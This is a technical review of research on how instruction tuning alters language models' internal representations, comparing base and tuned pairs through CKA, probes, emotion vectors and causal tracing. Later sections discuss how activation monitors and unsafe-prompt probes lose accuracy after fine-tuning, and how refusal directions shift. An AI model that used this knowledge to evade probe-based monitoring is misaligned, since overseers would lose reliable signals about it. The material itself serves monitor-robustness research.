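Zhao, Gong and colleagues ran two experiments to find which layers matter for what a model learns in tuning. In the first, they swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. Swapping the first fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered its MMLU accuracy by 0.001 and swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report a similar pattern across models and datasets. But the largest of these effects is three answers in a thousand, which is too small to show where an ability is located.

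The second experiment restricted new training to some layers. The researchers divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal segments and added LoRA matrices to one or more of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant. They then tested the models on school math problems. In OLMo2-7B, training only the second segment from the bottom gave an accuracy of 0.375, compared with 0.28 for training all layers. Training the middle three segments worked best in the 13B model (0.30 against 0.27), and training the second and third worked best in the 32B model (0.32 against 0.29).

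These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the best segments differed between models and the researchers picked them using the same scores. But the results for the outer layers support the same conclusion. Training only the last segment of OLMo2-1B scored 0.135, against 0.19 for all layers, and training only the first segment of the 13B model scored 0.22, against 0.27. For a test of recognizing toxic text, the researchers divided OLMo2-13B into ten segments instead. Accuracy was highest after training the fifth segment (0.477) and lowest after training the last (0.382).

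So the layers whose activations change most are not the best ones to train. These findings are compatible because differences between activations accumulate. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference between the tuned model's activation $x^T_l$ and the base model's activation $x^B_l$ is

$$x^T_l - x^B_l = (x^T_0 - x^B_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1}\left[\text{block}^T_k(x^T_k) - \text{block}^B_k(x^B_k)\right]$$

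The difference between the base and tuned activations at a given layer is the difference between their starting vectors plus the differences in what each earlier layer added. If tuning changed only the weights of layer 5, the activations could still differ at layer 60, and the layers in between could enlarge the difference or cancel it. A large difference at the last layer therefore doesn't show that tuning mainly changed that layer's weights.

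Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared weights directly. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B on a separate dataset, the change in its attention weights was about 0.05 in early layers and more than 0.10 in the last one. They suggest this is because the training signal is strongest near the output, but this comparison alone doesn't test that explanation.

### Results depend on the input texts

Instead of CKA, Wolfram and Schein used a measure based on which texts each layer places close together. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models and saved the activation at the last token in every layer. For each text $x$ in the dataset $D$, they found the $k = 10$ other texts with the closest activations by cosine distance. If $U_k(x,f)$ is the set of neighbors in layer $f$ of one model and $U_k(x,g)$ is the set in layer $g$ of another, the similarity of the two layers is the average share of neighbors they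 have in common:

$$M_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left|U_k(x,f) \cap U_k(x,g)\right|$$

Two random sets of neighbors would score about 0.005. For one text, about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbors. Many of those neighbors ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six neighbors, none of which were among the ten at Llama's layer 10.

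For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were on average more alike than other layers. The 24 models included Falcon Mamba 7B, a state-space model, so the pattern isn't confined to transformers. But relative depth only roughly predicted which layers corresponded. The early layers of Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) and Mistral 7B (32 layers) matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the Llama model corresponded to only a few in the Mistral model. This is another reason not to read much into small differences between families in the relative depth at which a probe peaks.

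Wolfram and Schein applied their measure to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. On web text, corresponding layers were similar at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, the late layers were much less similar. Both comparisons used the same two models, so the difference must come from the texts. They report this result only as heat maps for one pair of models, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, as is whether it occurs in other models.

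They offer two possible explanations for the change in late layers. These layers may perform functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers handle basic grammar and other work that both versions need. Alternatively, the developers may have tuned only the late layers. That could account for where the models differ, but would not by itself explain why the same layers remain similar on web text. A third possibility is that the difference comes from measuring at the last token. At the end of an instruction, a base model may prepare to continue the instruction while a tuned model prepares to answer it, whereas at the end of a news article both have a similar task. The similarity scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

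Zhao, Ziser and Cohen also found that their results depended on the inputs when they tested their models on seven tasks left out of training. In the later layers, the tuned model was still more similar to the specialists than the base model was, but its similarity varied widely between tasks, and the researchers could no longer identify transition layers. Their three-way division therefore describes how the model handles tasks it was trained on and may not apply to text in general.

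Inputs can also change which layers appear to correspond across models. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of letters, digits and punctuation, early and late layers from different models resembled one another regardless of depth. These layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, so two strings ending in "Uc" would be neighbors. The middle layers did not group strings this way and differed between models.

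The measured effect of tuning therefore depends on the inputs as well as the matched pair. A researcher who compared the Gemma pair only on web text could conclude that tuning had hardly changed the model, and so underestimate how much tuning might contribute to a gap between model families on instructions. Bouwens's task prompts are closer to IFEval than to news articles, which strengthens the case that tuning contributed to the late drop in Mistral.

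### Tuning effects differ between families

Even with the same inputs, tuning can have very different effects in different model families. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied how far a model shares representations across languages. They computed several measures within each base and tuned model, using 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages.

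One measure, interlingual local overlap (ILO), is based on the five nearest neighbors of each token's activation. It runs from 0, when languages are completely separate, to 1, when they are fully mixed. Another measure, $\lambda$, is the share of tokens whose activations fit a statistical model of another language's activations better than a model of their own language's. Both scores below come from the layer where the measure is highest.

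| Tuned models | Change in $\lambda$ | Change in ILO |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-560m | +0.63 | +0.12 |
| Four larger BLOOMZ models | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.09 to +0.15 |
| Five Qwen3 models and SmolLM3-3B | within ±0.03 | within ±0.03 |

The jump in $\lambda$ for BLOOMZ-560m, from 0.21 to 0.84, overstates the change. The measure uses only the directions that hold 98% of the variance. At the layer where $\lambda$ peaked, the base model had 20 such directions and the tuned model had two. In other models with this kind of collapse, a probe restricted to the two main directions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining directions was right at least 96% of the time. Language information had moved out of the directions that $\lambda$ uses, so a high value doesn't show that the languages had merged. ILO uses the full activations and gives a smaller change, but it still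 separates the BLOOM models from the other two families.

Holmström and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and SmolLM3 changed little because their base models already shared representations to nearly the highest degree the study found. This explanation fits the $\lambda$ results better than the ILO results. BLOOM-7.1B started with an ILO of 0.40 and gained at least 0.09, while Qwen3-0.6B started lower, at 0.35, and barely changed. The families also differ in tuning data and architecture, and either difference could explain why they responded differently.

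Comparing only tuned models can hide a difference between families that existed before tuning. Among the smallest models, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an ILO of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for BLOOM-560M. Tuning raised BLOOM's ILO to 0.37 and changed Qwen's by at most 0.03, leaving it between 0.32 and 0.38. The tuned models therefore differ by at most 0.05, while the base models differed by 0.10.

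The apparent effect of tuning also depends on the measure used. CKA between languages changed only marginally in every family, including BLOOM, where ILO rose clearly. Using CKA alone, tuning could appear to have little effect on how these models share representations across languages. Among the 21 base models, ILO also correlated much more strongly than CKA with how well training in English carried over to other languages (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.14).

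### Tuned models can look more alike

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found that tuning narrowed the gaps between families more broadly. It covers eight matched pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 7 billion to about 73 billion parameters. The main comparison used 14 questions with short fixed answers such as "yes" or "no", each in 16 versions that differed in wording and format.

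Guda took the activation at the last token of each prompt and removed the part pointing toward the model's predicted next token. Guda then focused on the few directions along which the remaining activations varied most, and measured whether activations in those directions were more similar between prompts for the same question than between prompts for different questions. The result is a Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average similarities divided by their standard deviation.

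| Measure | Eight base models | Eight tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between questions (Cohen's $d$) | 0.47–1.35 | 1.55–1.91 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 2.89–7.21 | 3.60–5.00 |
| Size of the effect of rewording a question | up to 0.26 | up to 0.063 |

Separation rose after tuning in all eight pairs, and its values were closer together among the tuned models. The largest gap between two base models was 0.88, compared with 0.36 between two tuned models. The number of dimensions did not rise or fall consistently, but its range also narrowed. Guda gives the highest base value as 5.36 in one passage and 7.21 elsewhere, but the range narrows with either figure. Someone studying only the tuned models would have found the families fairly similar on these measures and could have concluded that architecture and pretraining made little difference.

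This convergence may depend on the prompts. Many of them strictly specified the form of the answer, such as exactly one word, and tuning trains models to follow such instructions. The eight pairs might not converge this way on ordinary web text, where Wolfram and Schein found little difference between the two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The tuned models may also have different representations despite their similar scores. Guda computed the main directions separately for each model, so two models could separate the questions equally well using different properties of the prompts.

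Results from one pair hint that architecture could influence how much tuning changes a model's geometry. Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of several feed-forward networks in each layer. On several measures, tuning changed its geometry less than that of the other models. Guda suggests that Mixtral also distinguishes prompts by its choice of experts, which the residual stream doesn't fully show. But Mixtral is the only mixture-of-experts model among the eight pairs, so the difference could also come from its training.

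Guda also attributes the broader organization of the activations to architecture, partly because the base models already had it. In all of them, for instance, a few directions close to the prediction held the most tightly clustered structure. This shows that instruction tuning did not create the organization, but it doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because all eight base models are transformers that learned to predict the next token. Untrained copies of the same networks would show how much of the organization exists before training.

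## Probes trained separately on each version of a model

Researchers can test whether a particular property survives tuning, which CKA can't show, by training a new probe on each version of the model with the same texts and labels and comparing the results. Lu and colleagues did this for syntax. The probes show whether a linear classifier can decode the property from each version and which layers work best. Researchers who extract many vectors at once, such as one for each of many emotions, can also compare how the vectors are arranged in each version.

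Refitted probes can't show whether both versions represent the property along the same direction, because a new probe adapts to any rotation of the activations. A tuning effect of zero means the property is as easy to decode as before, but its representation may have changed.

### Emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell preregistered the main measures, the predicted directions and the smallest effects that would count before extracting anything from five of the six models. An earlier paper had already reported results for the sixth, the 27B base model.

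The texts were 205,200 short stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Every model read the same plain text with no chat template, so templates can't explain any difference between the versions. Hollowell averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all stories, the emotion's vector is

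$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\bar{h}_e - \bar{h})$$

The columns of $U$ are the main directions of variation in 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, and together they cover half the variance. Removing them is meant to strip out general features of text, such as word frequency and formatting. Hollowell computed the averages and $U$ separately for each model, so nothing carries over from the base version to the tuned one.

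Hollowell then found the directions along which the 171 vectors vary most. In all six models, an emotion's position along the first of these directions correlated with human ratings of its valence (how pleasant it is), and its position along the second correlated with ratings of its arousal (how intense or activating it is). The ratings come from a 1977 study and cover 45 of the emotions.

| Gemma 2 size | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
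|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Hollowell had set a floor for each measure, the smallest change that would count as an effect. The floor for correlations was 0.15, based on the standard error of the difference between two correlations that are each computed from 45 items. This error is $\sqrt{2/42} \approx 0.22$ on Fisher's $z$ scale, which makes sampling error roughly the same for weak and strong correlations. For correlations near 0.6, that corresponds to about 0.14, which Hollowell rounded up. The floor for the share of variance along each main direction was one percentage point.

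Averaged over the three sizes, tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. Hollowell had predicted that both would rise. Neither change reached the floor, nor did the change in any other registered measure that had a floor at that layer.

These results limit how large the effects of tuning could be, but don't rule out small ones. The floor of 0.15 is stricter than necessary because it treats the two correlations as if they came from separate samples, when both use the same 45 emotions. In a later analysis that wasn't preregistered, Hollowell resampled the emotions in the same way for every model. The 95% intervals were 0.030 to 0.091 for the rise in the valence correlation and 0.045 to 0.129 for the fall in the arousal correlation, so tuning probably does shift both slightly.

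Comparing only tuned models would not have been misleading for valence. Tuning raised the correlation by nearly the same amount at each size, so the 27B model's lead over the 2B model was 0.010 among base models and 0.008 among tuned ones. For arousal, tuning lowered the 2B model's score more than the 27B model's, which widened the lead from 0.168 to 0.215.

The arousal scores also depend heavily on the choice of layer. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell used layer 17 and registered layer 18 as a check. Using layer 18 instead raises the 2B base model's arousal correlation from 0.499 to 0.656, a larger change than any tuning effect in the table, and cuts the 27B base model's lead to 0.012. Hollowell's figures also imply that tuning lowers the 2B model's arousal correlation by about 0.20 at layer 18. That exceeds the floor for this size, although the average over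 the three sizes would not.

### Where tuning did change the emotion vectors

One registered measure did exceed its floor, but it covers many layers instead of one. Hollowell measured how consistently each model arranges the 171 emotions across the second half of its layers. Tuning raised this score by 0.014, against a floor of 0.01. The whole increase came from the final layer of the 27B base model, where the arrangement differs from that in the model's other late layers. The tuned model's arrangement changes much less at that layer.

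The same layers stand out in a direct comparison of the two versions. Hollowell correlated the similarities between all pairs of emotions in the base model with those in the tuned model, and subtracted the result from 1. At 27B the difference was 0.006 at layer 43, 0.088 at layer 44 and 0.176 at layer 45, the last. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also found the largest changes near the end of OLMo 2. In Gemma 2 27B, however, the base model is the unusual version, so an apparent effect of tuning can come from an oddity in either version.

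Summary scores can also hide changes to particular emotions. Hollowell aligned each base model's map of valence and arousal with its tuned version's and measured how far each emotion moved. "Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the 13 that moved furthest at all three sizes. The full rankings for the 2B and 27B models correlated at 0.81, so tuning seems to consistently affect some emotions more than others. This analysis was exploratory. Hollowell also tested whether a category of moral emotions explained the ranking and found no detectable effect.

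Refitting can miss differences between versions of a model, as another exploratory test shows. Hollowell took the emotion vectors from each tuned model and measured how strongly the activations of both versions pointed along them while the models read neutral dialogues. After each model's average activation was subtracted, the base and tuned measurements correlated at 0.83 for 2B and 0.95 for 27B, but at −0.12 for 9B. The 9B mismatch came from a few dimensions with very high variance, and leaving out 21 of the 3,584 dimensions raised the correlation to 0.96. The refitted measures changed little at 9B.

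### Readability by depth

Hollowell also used the logit lens to find the layer at which an emotion's vector starts to point toward the emotion's own word. This method applies the model's final normalization and output weights to a vector from an earlier layer to score each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Hollowell did this for the 140 emotions whose names are single tokens, and called a layer readable if the median rank of their names was in the top 10,000.

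In the base and tuned 2B and 9B models, the median rank was between 3,700 and 5,100 at layer 0, the output of the first transformer block, and never rose above 7,750. In both 27B models, it started near 128,000, the rank expected by chance, and was still around 25,500 at layer 21. At layer 23, halfway through the network, it dropped to about 6,300 in the base model and 3,700 in the tuned one.

The base models show the same difference, so tuning did not create it, which a study of tuned models alone could not have established. Architecture may not be the cause either, because the 27B model differs from the 2B and 9B models in both size and training method. Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones by distillation from a larger model. The number of layers is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 9B model has 42 and the 27B model has 46. Separating the remaining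 factors would require training models of two sizes by the same method.

The layer at which the 27B models become readable also depends on the test's cutoff. With a cutoff of 1,000 instead of 10,000, they become readable at layer 29, and with a cutoff of 100, at layer 34. The models could still have information about emotion before layer 23. When Hollowell built emotion vectors from the models' token embeddings alone, before any layer had run, the vectors' main direction already correlated with valence at 0.48. The early layers may hold the information in directions that the output weights don't read.

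The way the vectors are prepared can itself create an apparent tuning effect. Leaving in $UU^\top$ raises the tuned 2B model's median rank at layer 0 to 14,800, while the other three small models stay readable. A researcher who left it in could have concluded that tuning delays readability in the 2B model.

### Shared texts and other emotion studies

All six models read the same stories, so some of the similarity between them must come from the stories. Hollowell tested how much by fitting a rotation and rescaling that mapped one model's emotion vectors onto another's, then using it to predict emotions left out of the fit. Across the fifteen pairs of models, all but one of the predictions were closest to the correct emotion. In a harder version, the two sets of vectors came from stories on different topics, and 87–92% of predictions were correct. Word counts alone, without a language model,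 reached 88% on the same split.

Much of the shared arrangement can therefore be recovered from the words in the stories, and averaging over a long stretch of text would probably preserve it however tuning changed the model, so the small tuning effects are less surprising. They are good evidence that tuned models still encode emotional vocabulary in much the same way, but weaker evidence about how the models represent emotion when they use it to write a reply.

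Studies of other model families report broadly similar results, according to Hollowell's summaries. Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to tell apart six emotions and a neutral class in about 400,000 Reddit comments. Probe accuracy differed by only a few points between base and fine-tuned versions, and was already between 0.69 and 0.76 for the base models. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 and found that tuning largely preserved the order of emotions along the main directions. However, distances between neighboring emotions were more distorted in the tuned models, which a probe's accuracy might not reveal. Keeman (2026) also used matched pairs of Llama and Gemma models, but combined probes with activation patching.

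### Predicting brain activity

A refitted probe can predict something other than a text label. Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, used models that take video as input to predict the brain activity of four people watching films in an fMRI scanner. For each layer, they trained a linear regression from the model's activations to the response at each point in the brain, then tested it on a film left out of training. They calculated a normalized alignment score by dividing the resulting correlation by an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts the same responses.

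As a group, the tuned video models scored about 9% higher than two pretrained models that also took written prompts, and about 15% higher than two other models without instruction tuning, which took only video and audio. Oota and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to tuning, because the models also differ in scale, training data and architecture. To reduce these confounds, they compared two models before and after tuning:

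| Gain in alignment after tuning | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.139 |
| InternVL-8B | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.110 |

Both models improved at every layer. Oota and colleagues describe the gains as concentrated in early layers for Qwen and in middle and late layers for InternVL. The Qwen trend is clear, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between depth and gain. For InternVL the correlation is weak (0.34, $p = 0.074$) and the model's largest gain was at layer 1, so a fairly even improvement across layers fits the data about as well.

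Tuning raised Qwen relative to InternVL by 0.084 in early layers but by only 0.029 in late ones. Someone comparing only the tuned models could therefore mistake the resulting difference in the shape of their curves for a difference in how the architectures process video.

The Qwen comparison isolates the effect of tuning only if both checkpoints come from the same pretraining run and the untuned one has had no instruction training. There is some doubt about whether the pair meets these conditions. The study calls the untuned checkpoint a pretrained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, but its list of models describes Qwen-2.5-VL as instruction-tuned and Qwen-2.5-Omni as the Qwen model without instruction tuning.

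A larger problem is that the two versions did not process the same text. Both received the same video and the prompt "Describe the video", but Oota and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens that each model generated in response. If the tuned model wrote a fuller or more accurate description, its activations could predict brain activity better because they came from more relevant words. The gains were largest at layer 1 in both models, which fits this explanation, because activations in the earliest layers still largely reflect the current token. Removing the prompt also lowered the tuned Qwen model's alignment from 0.746 to 0.639, a drop of the same order as the tuning effects.

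The same issue affects a second comparison of the Qwen pair. Oota and colleagues gave both versions 13 different instructions about the same videos, and tested whether instructions with similar meanings led to similar activations. At the three layers they report in detail, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.68 to 0.78 in the untuned model and 0.08 to 0.14 in the tuned model. They conclude that the untuned model's activations follow the wording of the instruction, while the tuned model's depend more on the task. The difference in correlation is a much larger change in geometry than any Hollowell found. But an untuned model that repeated or continued the instruction, instead of carrying it out, would produce the same result.

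### Input tokens and output tokens

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, probed models' input and output separately. They used five tasks with yes-or-no answers, including whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a short text makes sense. One text states that Ali is 35 years older than Wei and then calls Ali either Wei's parent or Wei's child. At each layer of models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, they trained two linear probes to predict the correct answer, one from activations averaged over the text under judgment and the other from activations from the model's answer.

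Probes on the tokens of the text had very similar accuracy curves in the base and tuned models. Accuracy was slightly higher in the upper layers of the tuned models, but it peaked at the same layer. Probes on the answer tokens were substantially more accurate in the tuned models. Both comparisons used the same models, tasks and type of probe, so whether tuning seems to matter depends on which tokens the researcher probes.

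Waldis and colleagues also tested the role of instructions by blocking attention to them. When they prevented the text's tokens from attending to the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points and probe accuracy on the text fell by 0.8. When they hid the instruction from all later tokens, the models' accuracy fell by 58.0 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 on the text and 3.0 on the answer. Some of the 58-point drop may have occurred because the models no longer had access to the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". Even so, the models seem to extract much of the information they need from the text even without access to the question.

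They conclude that tuning mainly changes how a model expresses information that it already encodes. The results on the text support the claim that the information was there before tuning. The results on the answer are harder to interpret, because an answer token may reveal what the model decided. If a model is right 90% of the time, a probe that only recognizes "yes" and "no" will also be right 90% of the time. The answer probes agreed most with the models' actual answers in the earliest layers, as one would expect if the probes were partly reading the word. The higher probe accuracy after tuning could then mostly reflect better answers.

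*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found a similar difference between probe results and the models' answers. In one task, models had to decide whether a sentence with an added adjective implies the sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief does not imply the arrest of a thief. The researchers trained probes on activations from the question at every fifth layer, using matched pairs of base and tuned models from four families. Probe accuracy was above a random baseline, usually peaked in the middle layers, and showed similar trends in both versions.

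The models' own scores on this task changed far more. After tuning, the score (a weighted F1, out of 100) fell from 78 to 18 in Llama 2 7B, from 78 to 21 in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and from 78 to 30 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 78 to 75 in CodeLlama 7B. Three base models scored exactly 78.49, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time. The three large drops therefore probably don't mean that the tuned models lost an ability. Tuning may have changed which answer the models preferred, while the information that the probes used was present both before and after tuning.

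### Choosing which tokens to probe

The ranking of model families can depend on which tokens a study probes. Waldis and colleagues found slightly more task information in OLMo 2 than in Llama 3.1 when they probed the text's tokens, but substantially less when they probed the answer tokens.

They also found that probe accuracy peaked around the middle layers in Llama and OLMo but in the upper third of the network in Qwen, and they describe such differences as varying with architecture. When they compared base and tuned models, tuning did not move the peak on the text's tokens, so it is unlikely to explain Qwen's later peak there unless it affects the families differently. Pretraining data could still explain the later peak, so the result does not show that architecture is the cause.

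Averaging over tokens can matter as much as position. Hollowell reports that Zhang and Zhong's emotion probes performed at chance on the embedding of a text's last token. Hollowell found a clear valence signal in the same kind of embeddings after averaging over nearly all of a story. The two results are compatible because the last token might be a period, which carries little information about emotion by itself, whereas an average includes every emotional word in the text.

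Probing a base model and its tuned version on the same input words tests whether tuning changed how the model processes a text. Probing each model's own answer also picks up differences in the text the two versions generated. To remove those differences, both versions can be given the same prewritten answer and probed on its tokens. Any remaining difference would come from the weights. Researchers can also probe the last token before the answer, but the tuned model may be the only one preparing to answer there, as in Wolfram and Schein's comparison on instructions. A tuning effect at that token could be large even if the two versions represent the rest of the text in the same way. Patching one token position at a time can test which of these activations the answer depends on.

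## Probes trained on the base model and applied to its tuned version

To test whether a property keeps the same direction after tuning, researchers train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned model's activations. They can do this because both models in a matched pair have the same number of layers and the same activation width. Refitted probes can't show whether the direction stayed the same.

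Many transfer studies score probes by AUC (area under the ROC curve). AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example, such as a true statement, higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A direction can rotate while its probe still works

Suppose a base model's activations have two dimensions. True statements cluster around $(1, 0)$ and false ones around $(-1, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe has weights $(1, 0)$, so a statement's score is its first coordinate. The two groups' average scores differ by 2, which gives an AUC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

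Now suppose that tuning rotates every activation by an angle $\theta$. The centers of the clusters move to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$, so the old probe's average scores are only $2\cos\theta$ apart:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

| Rotation | Transferred probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 |
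| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |

A rotation of 30 degrees has little effect on the transferred probe because the cosine of 30° is 0.87. After a rotation of 90 degrees, the probe does no better than guessing, although the activations contain as much information as before. A refitted probe with weights $(0, 1)$ recovers all of that information.

Tuning can also shift every activation by the same amount. Adding $(3, 0)$ to the original activations moves the centers to $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The transferred probe's AUC is still 0.92 because the shift doesn't change how it ranks the statements. But if the probe labels a statement true whenever its score is above zero, it now labels about 98% of the false statements true, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 51%.

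### Refitting can succeed where transfer fails

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found this pattern in real models. Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then fine-tuned the models further with LoRA. In 43% of the cases tested, the unchanged probe lost at least 0.05 of AUC. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly survived but moved away from the direction the original probe used. Both models were already post-trained, so these figures measure the effect of further fine-tuning, not the step from base to tuned.

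The losses also depended on the property being probed. Across all the updates that Duan tested, including some that only stored the weights at lower precision, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% of cases for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. However, the personal-information probes had a median AUC of 0.85 before any update, compared with 0.99 for the others. The same rotation lowers a probe's AUC less when the probe separates the two classes by a wide margin, so the gap doesn't prove that tuning moved one property's representation further than the other's.

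The changes can also be more complex than a rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports small-scale experiments in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Dingeto then ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) between their activations. The map needed no labels and restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

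### Facts and truth in Llama and Mistral

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each with its developer's instruct model and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The test items were short true or false statements about topics such as cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words.

The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where the models store facts. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" differ only in the city. The researchers patched one activation at a time from the true statement into the false one and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token and found that the activations that affected the answer were mostly at the subject, the object and the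 last token.

The maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama had correlations from about 0.98 to above 0.99 on seven datasets, and Mistral's were similar. Among the versions with only supervised fine-tuning, the one clear exception was Mistral on negated statements about Spanish words. That model favored "TRUE" even for false statements, so patching could not show where it stored the facts.

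The correlations may overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, so many entries match automatically. Even so, individual locations differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The safest conclusion is that the same few locations matter most in both versions. The contents of those locations did change somewhat. Patching activations from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching from the tuned model into the base model often failed. Tuned models can apparently still use the base model's representations of facts, but they also have some representations that the base model can't use.

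For truth, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation of false statements from that of true ones and used the result as a probe's weights. The base and tuned directions had high cosine similarity. The researchers then tested the probes on each of six datasets after training them on the other five. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test statements | Llama base, own probe | Llama Instruct, own probe | Llama Instruct, base probe | Mistral base, own probe | Mistral Instruct, own probe | Mistral Instruct, base probe |
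|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Science facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

On the instruct models, the base model's probe was never more than 2.3 points worse than the instruct model's own probe, and it did better in seven of twelve comparisons. The instruct model's own probe is not an upper limit, because it also had to generalize to a new topic. The results don't cover the Mistral version with only supervised fine-tuning, which Du and colleagues left out because it performed at chance on these datasets. They also don't show that the models use the probe's direction when they answer.

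In the results for cities, tuning also hides a difference between families. Mistral leads Llama by about 13 points among base models but by only about 1 point among instruct models. Llama's base probe scores 81.1% on the base model and 95.9% on the instruct model, so Llama's improvement doesn't require a new direction. Tuning may have moved true and false statements further apart along the original direction. It may also have shifted all the scores relative to the probe's cutoff, which can raise accuracy as well as lower it.

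Du and colleagues found much less similarity for refusal. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the directions of both tuned versions. But they computed candidate directions at every layer and token position and kept one for each model. If the chosen positions differed between versions, that alone could lower the similarity.

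The results of such comparisons can depend heavily on the layer. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an early informal experiment, extracted vectors for concepts such as sycophancy from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The two versions' vectors were nearly identical in the first layers and then became less alike. For some concepts, their similarity rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11.

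### Harmful requests after distillation and instruction tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured rotation and transfer in the same models. The study used four base models, along with the developer's instruction-tuned version of each and a distilled version that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

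The probes learned to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a dataset that pairs requests with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" All models received plain text, and Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. The test prompts always came from types that were absent from the training data.

Tsatsos measured rotation as the angle between the base model's "safety direction" and its successor's at the same layer. A model's safety direction is its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. Tsatsos first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, a few coordinates with very large values largely determined the angle, and the cosine for one pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out.

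| Base model | AUC on base | AUC change, distilled | AUC change, tuned | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
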